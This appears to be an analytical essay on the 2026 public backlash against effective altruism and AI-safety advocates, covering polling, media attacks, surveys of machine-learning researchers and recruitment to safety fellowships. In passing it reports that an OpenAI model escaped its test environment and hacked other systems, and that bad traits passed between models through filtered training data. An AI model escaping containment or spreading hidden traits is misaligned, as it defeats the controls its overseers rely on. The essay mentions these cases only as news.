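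The thread had 173 million views by 25 September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Fewer people than that saw it, since one person can view a thread several times, but few warnings about AI have probably reached a larger audience. Johnston also cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year.

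Journalists then looked into Coxon's past. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had spent his formative years in London's rationalist circles, and Josh Marshall repeated this in Talking Points Memo. Many people probably first heard of the rationalists through this coverage of a man who had just frightened them.

Marshall called effective altruism's basic advice, to choose charities and careers by evidence rather than sentiment, "almost impossible to disagree with". He found much of the rest of the movement absurd, but he left open whether AI was dangerous and told his readers that he didn't know enough to settle the question. Cegłowski had been in the same position ten years earlier and had treated the believers' oddness as a reason to doubt them, while Marshall took it as a reason to find out more.

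The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that he had taken the story more or less at face value until his son looked into it. He then learned that Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, before working on large AI models. He also cited a report that Coxon had received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that funds effective altruism. Goertzel concluded that Coxon was a long-standing believer in AI doom who had joined the companies, waited for a good moment and gone public with help from his friends.

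He called Coxon "the real thing technically", thought his fear seemed heartfelt, and said he would probably hire him if not for his views on doom. He did not accuse Coxon of overrating himself. He objected that the public had heard a story about a programmer alarmed by his own work, when Coxon had been alarmed before he did that work.

That objection has some force, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a reader thinks the AI companies are equally likely to be reckless or careful. A researcher with no previous opinion has a 10% chance of resigning in alarm if they are reckless and a 1% chance if they are careful. His resignation is ten times as likely if they are reckless, so it should raise the reader's belief that they are reckless from 50% to 91%. For a researcher who already feared AI, the chances might be 20% and 10%. His resignation is only twice as likely if they are reckless,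 so it should raise the reader's belief to 67%.

Coxon's history makes his resignation weaker evidence, though still evidence. But if he describes something the companies did and other employees confirm it, where he spent 2021 no longer matters. His early belief in the danger may also have been correct, and if so, it is a poor reason to dismiss him.

### What the attackers objected to

Goertzel wrote as an individual who had long disliked the movement's ideas. Johnston wanted to know who else was behind the backlash. He campaigns to make AI companies more accountable to the public, so he had a stake in the answer.

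Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, and identified dozens of accounts that had helped to spread the attacks. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and charted how often each appeared daily. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the testing organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. People had long made such arguments, but he found that each became much more frequent straight after Coxon's resignation. An essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about slowing AI development probably also prompted some of the attacks, especially those on METR.

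Much of the posting came from accounts connected with the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, including those of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading The Future, an advocacy group with industry ties. Johnston concluded that the attackers were running the kind of messaging campaign they accused AI-safety advocates of running. He acknowledged that the safety groups are also well funded and deserve scrutiny. He also noted that some of the busiest critics had no known links to industry. A few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as hype that helps AI companies.

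Johnston's analysis is good evidence that politically connected accounts promoted the backlash, but much weaker evidence of what critics in general disliked, because he selected accounts that were already taking part. Keyword searches also find only what the researcher thinks to look for. A search for "cult" and "woke" will miss a post that says only that these people think they are better than everyone else.

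Even so, the best-known attacks were mostly about other things. Parker Thayer, a researcher who examined how the thread spread, called it the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. According to Ough, Thayer pointed to accounts that had promoted the thread in its first minutes, and to two donors to AI safety, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op". Such critics think strict rules would benefit the big AI companies because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. That motive is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the thread's accusation that Anthropic itself was gambling with people's lives.

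Calling effective altruism a cult comes closer to accusing it of superiority, since people expect cults to think that only they know the truth. But the word also suggests that members are gullible and obey a leader, which is nearly the opposite of thinking too highly of their own judgement. Talk of superiority was easier to find in longer commentary, such as Duncan's essay about people who believe they think more clearly than everyone else.

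The government's slogans were about loyalty. A Pentagon account posted that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. At around the same time, President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Singer (2026) reports in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that an internal White House memo accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families". On its face, the joke about shrimp accuses them of caring about the wrong creatures, but it may partly reflect resentment of people who seem to think they are more moral than others, like the resentment meat-eaters felt towards vegetarians in the experiments.

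Most of these attacks accused advocates of belonging to a cult, taking a billionaire's money or voting for the Democrats, so a humbler manner would have done little to answer them. Advocates could have answered some of the attacks by being more open about who funds them and whom they know. Goertzel, for example, would have had less to reveal if every early report of the resignation had mentioned Coxon's background.

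Peter Singer's reply shows how easily a defence can make the original complaint worse. In his title, he tells critics that they attack the movement because they do not understand it. He also contrasted Trump's low approval ratings with the majority support that, according to The Economist, effective altruism enjoys among people familiar with its principles. Almost every American has an opinion of the president, but if the 2025 survey is still a guide, only about 1% to 2% of adults knew what effective altruism was. Roughly two-thirds of them liked it, or about 1% of all adults. By the time Singer wrote, the publicity in September had probably made the movement better known and increased the number of its opponents.

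### What pollsters found that autumn

Americans were worried about AI before Coxon resigned. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation.

The polls taken after the resignation gave a similar impression. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative. It also found that the public wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Three other polls asked about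 the seriousness of the risks, the threat to human survival and the speed of development: YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll described in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Question | Answers |
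|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
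| AP-NORC, published 8 October | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival do not necessarily agree with Yudkowsky. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% preferred that the companies slow down.

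Opinion did not change on every question, either. In the September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll described the September figure as little changed from its poll in March, six months before Coxon resigned. Most of the increase therefore came before the resignation, and before most people had any reason to think about rationalists. Together with the Blue Rose finding, this suggests that Coxon made people think about AI more often without greatly changing how harmful they expected it to be in everyday life.

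The people most wary of AI also have little in common with LessWrong readers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults from autumn 2025. More than half thought that AI as capable as human experts should never be developed, or should be developed only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. This group leaned female and older, and 30% had never used AI tools. The strongest supporters of development were mostly men, and were more likely than others to be young and to work in technology. Many Americans evidently became cautious about AI without resembling the movement's members, and probably without having heard of the movement.

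### Why rising concern does not clear the reputation

These polls can't show whether being called a cult harmed the movement, because they don't measure what people would have thought without that label.

Suppose the frightening news of September alone would have raised concern about AI from 55% to 75%, but attacks on the messengers reduced it by five points. A pollster would find that concern had risen from 55% to 70%. The attacks would look harmless, or even helpful, although they had reduced the movement's gains by a quarter.

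The news that month could have hidden such a loss. Besides Coxon's thread, people heard the heads of leading AI companies endorse ways of pacing development. Reports had also come out that an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face. Any of these could have raised concern, whatever people thought of effective altruists.

National averages can also hide opposite reactions. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end the human race. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. In a population split equally between the two groups, overall concern would have risen from 43.5% to 52.5%, even though it fell one point among conservatives.

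It is doubtful that the movement's reputation explains the absence of any rise among conservatives, even though critics tied the movement to the Democrats. The comparison covers three years, so much of the gap could have opened before the backlash. Conservatives also had other reasons to resist. Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China will gain an advantage, and many people take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already support. The focus groups that Engagious ran in July and August, before Coxon resigned, give another reason for doubt. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, even though few people would think of Musk as a spokesman for effective altruism.

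Conservatives were still concerned about AI. Large majorities of Americans wanted the government to make sure that people keep control of it, and Ortutay and Sanders found that concern about the speed of development crossed party lines. In the same poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. If the White House hoped to discredit the case for regulation by associating it with effective altruism, it had not persuaded the country by early October.

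It may not have needed to, because a president can block a law that most voters support, so a reputation that puts off a few powerful people may do more damage than one that puts off millions. Johnston thought the backlash was working "in many ways", and his evidence was that politicians had adopted its arguments. This does not show that the movement's reputation changed any politician's mind. An official who wants to beat China to advanced AI has a reason to oppose a slowdown whoever proposes it, and may use effective altruism's bad name only because it is a convenient slogan.

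A survey experiment could separate these possibilities, at least for the public. Pollsters could tell everyone in a sample about Coxon's warning, tell a random half about his rationalist background as well, and then ask everyone how worried they were. They would need roughly 1,600 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference from a starting level of about 50%. A third group could hear that he came from a movement whose members think they reason better than other people, which would show whether any drop in worry came from his affiliation or from the supposed arrogance.

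### Whether people trust those who give the warning

Most polls measure opinion of AI or of the companies that build it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. This distrust is a disadvantage for Amodei and Altman when they warn of danger. It may have helped Coxon, who was criticising his employers, although opponents soon argued that he and his employers belonged to the same network.

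The Bryson Gillette survey came closer to measuring opinion of the advocates, with a question about whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of the respondents, 69% named either AI researchers at universities or non-profit organisations, or international bodies. Far fewer named companies or their leaders.

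That seems encouraging for the AI-risk community, many of whose members are researchers at universities or non-profits, though respondents were judging a job description. Someone who trusts "AI researchers at non-profits" may be imagining a cautious scientist, and might answer differently about a named organisation that once employed Yudkowsky's friends and receives money from Moskovitz. The survey also predates the backlash by almost a year.

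About one in five people trusted nobody on AI safety, rising to 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term effects and 29% among conservatives. Bryson Gillette also found that opponents of AI development were the most likely to trust no one. People who fear AI therefore won't necessarily listen to those who warn about it. Some seem to distrust everyone connected with the technology, including those who agree with them.

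This distrust had no obvious connection with effective altruism, which hardly any of these people could have described. A campaigner facing it would need to find speakers whom a particular audience already trusts. *Messages, frames and messengers* argues that AI safety lacks an organisation like Climate Outreach, which tests messages about climate change and trains trusted people to deliver them.

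The focus groups offer one clue about how such speakers should talk. The first script included the argument that AI is making people dumber. This did not impress participants much, because those who used AI did not think it was making them dumber, although they worried about its effect on children. Engagious replaced the line with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The same groups had supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so a speaker could win their support for regulation without first convincing them that he had seen a danger they had missed.

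## What happened with machine-learning researchers and possible recruits

A campaign for regulation can succeed without the support of many scientists, but safety research needs skilled researchers. Most of them have to come from machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI, or from the universities where effective altruists and safety organisations recruit. Some may stay away if they expect the communities to look down on them.

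### What researchers objected to in 2022

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

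The researchers disagreed about both arguments. Some thought that engineers would solve these problems in the normal course of building AI, or that testing would catch faults before release. Others thought designers would never give a machine an objective that led it to resist them. About 22% said humanity would never build advanced AI, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it.

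The common objections were all to the ideas, not to the people who held them. But Gates had asked about the ideas, and a polite interviewee who found the AI-risk community insufferable might not have said so.

Of the 55 researchers who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Many of the others had different priorities, thought they were a poor fit, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Gates seldom raised the subject with people who had rejected the arguments, so the share interested among all 97 was probably lower.

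When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. Both figures are self-reported, and Gates had no comparison group. Even so, many researchers seem willing to consider the arguments seriously when someone spends an hour or so discussing them one to one.

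### Technical texts and "toxic" words

Gates and a colleague then had about 28 researchers rate texts and talks introducing AI safety on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they were. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, rated highest. Gates's own talk about the interviews and an article by Samuel Bowman, another machine-learning researcher, came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which effective altruists tend to admire, came last.

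In their comments, the researchers asked for evidence and for authors from their own field, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. One reader of the results suspected that status explained much of this, since people may dismiss a stranger's argument as speculative but call it deep if it comes from someone they respect. Status cannot be the whole explanation, because Russell and Schulman were at least as eminent as Steinhardt, and Gates was not an AI researcher.

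The texts also made different claims. Steinhardt's posts hardly mentioned alignment and did not argue that AI might cause extinction, so researchers could enjoy them without accepting anything controversial. The test therefore measured which texts researchers liked, not which ones changed their minds.

Some rationalists were uneasy about the lesson. When one suggested starting with the least controversial arguments and giving people time to think about them, another replied that this sounded like propaganda and that rationalists should choose arguments for their truth rather than their persuasiveness. That is a good rule, and a writer can follow it while still starting with the true argument that a particular reader is best able to judge.

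At about the same time, an account of the field that drew on one machine-learning researcher's experience described "safety" and "value alignment" as "generally toxic words". It reported that colleagues often dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction, but that "safety" was becoming more respectable because it was associated with reliability and with making systems harder to fool. A reader objected that researchers had appeared more sympathetic in a 2016 survey. The reply was that people may call a problem important in a survey and still think nobody should be working on it yet.

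That was in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the standing of safety work has since changed a great deal. By Silva and Oduro's count, the share of safety papers at major AI conferences rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited outside researchers to apply for a safety fellowship, asking for work that was "empirically grounded" and relevant to the broader research community. Anthropic runs a similar programme. In one of its projects, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Bad traits passed between models in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data. Researchers now have many examples from existing systems, which they had asked for in 2022.

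### Manner, unfamiliarity or disagreement

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about one in eleven worked on AI safety. People already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

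Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | What it means | Never or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than people | 58% |
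| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing how variables depend on one another | 41% |

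Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The safety researchers, who knew these terms and were much more worried than everyone else, may have produced much of that. Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, because someone who thinks the whole subject is silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004, so people who do not know the term may simply not have read him.

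People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea called instrumental convergence.

If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, explaining the ideas should change people's minds. Field tested this by giving each respondent one short passage, either a warning about technology or a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, which is too few to reliably detect anything but a very large difference between passages. The contrast with Gates's interviews may also mean that people need a long conversation in which they can raise their own objections, rather than five minutes' reading.

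The researchers' own words best fit the explanation that they had reasoned disagreements. In both studies, sceptics gave reasons, such as that people could switch a dangerous system off or that current methods would never produce human-level AI. Some of those reasons now look weaker. AI systems have since solved famous problems in mathematics, which makes it much harder to say that current progress gives no sign of advanced AI. Confidence in testing also looks weaker since an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment. But these reasons can still explain why someone stayed out of the field, even if they later proved wrong.

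There is less evidence that the community's manner put researchers off. One of Field's respondents compared a passage to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations from the growth of computing power, and another complained of drama without evidence. Both objected to a style of argument rather than to conceit. But neither Gates nor Field asked what researchers thought of the people in the AI-risk community, so both could easily have missed an effect of its reputation.

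Researchers could test this by giving machine-learning experts the same passage credited to different people, such as an eminent academic, an unknown student and a well-known rationalist. When a reader proposed a similar test in 2022, Gates agreed that status mattered but did not expect to have the time or money to run it.

In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often wasted time and slowed important progress, so it would be wrong to describe the field as hostile. About 43% thought people generally overstated the risks. Someone can hold all three of these views and not want to join a movement.

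### Whether to recruit from elite universities

Students usually meet these communities through a local group, a course or a fellowship, and effective altruists have put much of their effort into a few famous universities. Members have argued about this focus for years. In 2022, two members wrote that preferring people with elite backgrounds makes sense when choosing a chief executive or a co-founder, but not when filling junior jobs, where differences in competence matter less.

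One reader thought they had it backwards. An employer choosing between two 21-year-olds has little to go on, so it is easy and reasonable to rely on Oxford or Yale having already tested one of them. By 35, both have done work that an employer can examine, so where they studied should matter much less.

Someone who had helped to screen perhaps 10,000 job applicants at Rethink Priorities doubted that an elite degree was a useful shortcut for judging them. He had not noticed graduates of elite universities doing better on the organisation's test tasks. When a colleague questioned this, he counted 13 people who had attended a top-25 university among 41 researchers and executives, or 32%, and admitted that this might undercut his point. In effective altruism's 2019 survey, 22% of those who named their university had attended one in the top 20. At that rate, 41 staff would include about nine such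 people. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the two figures used different cut-offs.

Even if the shortcut is accurate, it leaves out many suitable people. Harvard has about 7,000 undergraduates and the University of Texas at Austin about 41,000. Suppose 40% of Harvard's students could do a job well, but only 10% of those at Texas. Texas would still have 4,100 suitable students, compared with 2,800 at Harvard. A recruiter who can visit only one campus might reasonably choose Harvard, where good candidates are easier to find, but one who can advertise online and give every applicant the same test has no reason to ignore Texas.

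Other members worried about gaps in such recruits' knowledge. One wrote that elitism lets "the people least in need of that help" decide how best to help the world. Another pointed out that many Oxford students can afford not to have a job. These objections are strongest for work on poverty, where experience of being poor is valuable and uncommon at Oxford. They are weaker for research on how neural networks work, though people with similar backgrounds may still all overlook the same question.

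The most openly elitist argument came from a psychology professor who had taught a course on effective altruism to about 80 students at a large American state university. He thought only three to five of them would be competitive for the movement's research jobs or good at explaining its ideas to the public. He guessed that most of these had IQs above about 135 and concluded that "cognitive elitism is mostly warranted". When a reader asked whether he was confusing intelligence with a taste for effective altruism, he accepted that his reasoning might be circular, since he had judged the students' intelligence mainly from their essays and contributions to discussion.

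His view is close to that of the people who drafted PELTIV, and a student who sensed it might well go elsewhere. But he also thought the movement underestimated how many very bright people study at less famous universities, and he wanted it to look for them.

### What members say about elitism

In effective altruism's 2020 survey, 540 people, about a quarter of the sample, wrote down something they disliked about the movement. The three most common complaints were elitism, a lack of diversity and a lack of interest in the causes the movement favours most.

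Some respondents complained about high standards. A researcher who reread these comments found that 75% did not seem to be about how members treated other people. Many of these respondents said explicitly that they did not think effective altruists looked down on anyone. They felt bad because the movement asked so much of them, or because everybody else in it seemed so talented. A welcoming group of very accomplished people can therefore make a newcomer feel inadequate without being arrogant.

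By the winter of 2023–24, after the collapse of FTX, members had other complaints. According to Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, 304 of 398 respondents gave reasons for being dissatisfied. The table shows the five reasons respondents most often called very important.

| Reason | Share of those giving reasons |
|---|---|
| How the movement ranks causes | 22% |
| Leadership | 20% |
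| Justice, equity, inclusion and diversity | 19% |
| Scandals | 18% |
| Too much focus on AI, extinction or the far future | 16% |

The researchers had a separate category for elitism, which they defined as problems such as a focus on certain schools. It did not make the top five, so fewer than 50 people called it very important, though some complaints about diversity probably overlap with it. The researchers counted overconfidence in another category, together with groupthink and excessive deference.

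In the same survey, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% said they had become more engaged. Rethink Priorities did not ask why their engagement had changed, so the difference cannot be attributed to elitism. About 31% had stopped using the name "effective altruism" while still promoting its projects or ideas, which suggests that many members thought the name had become a disadvantage.

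The movement's 2024 survey found that people who had joined that year were more satisfied than those who had joined before 2010 (7.55 versus 6.25 on a ten-point scale). White and non-white members were about equally satisfied, while men were more satisfied than everyone else (7.24 versus 6.88). If newcomers were commonly treated with contempt, they would probably be less satisfied. But a student who was treated with contempt at a first event and never went back would not have taken the survey.

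### Record applications

Fellowships that train AI-safety researchers have no obvious shortage of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, received 878 completed applications for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The tenth cohort had about 120 places, so roughly one applicant in 18 got in.

SPAR, a part-time remote programme, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, its largest round yet. In autumn 2025, it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

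These numbers do not show that the field's reputation is harmless, because good jobs and alarming news could have brought in many more people than the reputation drove away. MATS pays its fellows, gives them free housing, and reports that three-quarters of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

A larger applicant pool also does not necessarily contain more outstanding people. MATS analysed its own selection process and found that mentors had rated fellows about the same in four successive cohorts. It concluded that the applicant pool limited quality more than its selection method did. The programme may therefore still be missing some of the people it most wants.

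Training programmes can at least make sure they judge applicants fairly. For its tenth cohort, MATS began reviewing applications centrally and hid some information about applicants from reviewers. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* tracks applicants' gender and race. This is a sensible precaution for a field with a reputation for recruiting people like its existing members, but it can't help anyone who never applied.

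Rejection may drive away more willing recruits than arrogance does. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, one applicant, yeedrag (2025), reported spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS. SPAR rejected the same person by mistake, and admitted them only after two mentors asked what had happened. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, warns that repeated rejections can lead people to leave the field. It asks programmes to write kinder and more useful letters, but it also describes one group of applicants as "probably generally unskilled or not highly intelligent", which applicants could reasonably see as support for the critics' view.

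### When a reputation for brilliance attracts people

Some people like the idea of joining a group of geniuses. SPAR tells applicants that famous mentors and prestigious organisations usually attract the most competition, and a programme that rejects 17 of every 18 applicants may seem more desirable because it is so selective. Brennan's interviews suggest that a promise of becoming brilliant and important drew some readers to the rationalists.

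A reputation like this could change who applies without changing how many do. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 able students, half are attracted by talk of brilliance and half dislike it. If a programme describes itself plainly, 10% of each half apply, for a total of 100. If it presents itself as a home for exceptional minds, 16% of the first half and 4% of the second apply, which is also 100. The organisers would see no drop in applications, but 80 of the applicants would be people attracted by talk of brilliance, compared with 50 under the plain description.

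That might not matter if all 1,000 students would do equally good work, but it would if those who stayed away were better at working with others or at noticing their own mistakes. Alignment researchers told Berg and colleagues that they valued collaboration and a strong work ethic more than their peers assumed, so an advertisement that emphasised brilliance could misrepresent what they want in a colleague.

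### Asking the people who never joined

Surveys of members miss people who were put off and never joined. Suppose 1,000 students go to an introductory talk, and 300 of them find the speakers conceited and never return. Of the 700 who stay, 35 (5%) later complain of elitism. A survey of members would put the share bothered by elitism at 5%, although it bothered 335 of the original 1,000, about a third.

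A better survey would start with lists of everyone who had an early chance to join, such as students who signed in at one event, people who began a fellowship application but never finished it, and authors of machine-learning papers. It would put the same questions to those who joined and those who didn't. It should first ask people to explain in their own words why they went no further, because a question about arrogance would put the idea into their heads. After that, it would need to ask:

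- whether they had heard of effective altruism, rationalism or the AI-risk community before, and from whom;
- which of the main arguments about AI they accepted, and how important they thought the problem was;
- what they believed members thought of people like them, and whether this came from meeting members or from reading about them;
- whether money, time, visas, a rejection or a better offer had kept them out;
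- whether they had gone on to work on AI safety somewhere else.

The last question matters because a researcher who dislikes rationalists but joins a university safety laboratory still works on AI safety, even though the rationalist community has lost a recruit.

*What's your experience with elitism in EA?*, a June 2025 poll on the EA Forum, has some useful wording. It pairs opposite statements, such as "I feel invisible and inadequate in EA" and "I feel valued and capable within EA regardless of my background", and lets people agree with either, both or neither. Its author warned that it would mainly attract active forum users and people with strong feelings about elitism. Researchers would learn more by putting the same statements to a random sample of students who had left after one meeting.

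People are not always good at explaining why they did something, so an experiment would be better still. A fellowship could randomly send students one of two email invitations, one seeking "exceptional minds" and the other "people who do careful work", and compare how many applied and how well they did on the same test. If about 5% normally apply, the organisers would need roughly 2,300 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. For a programme that already receives more than 2,000 applications a round, this would take little more work than writing a second email.
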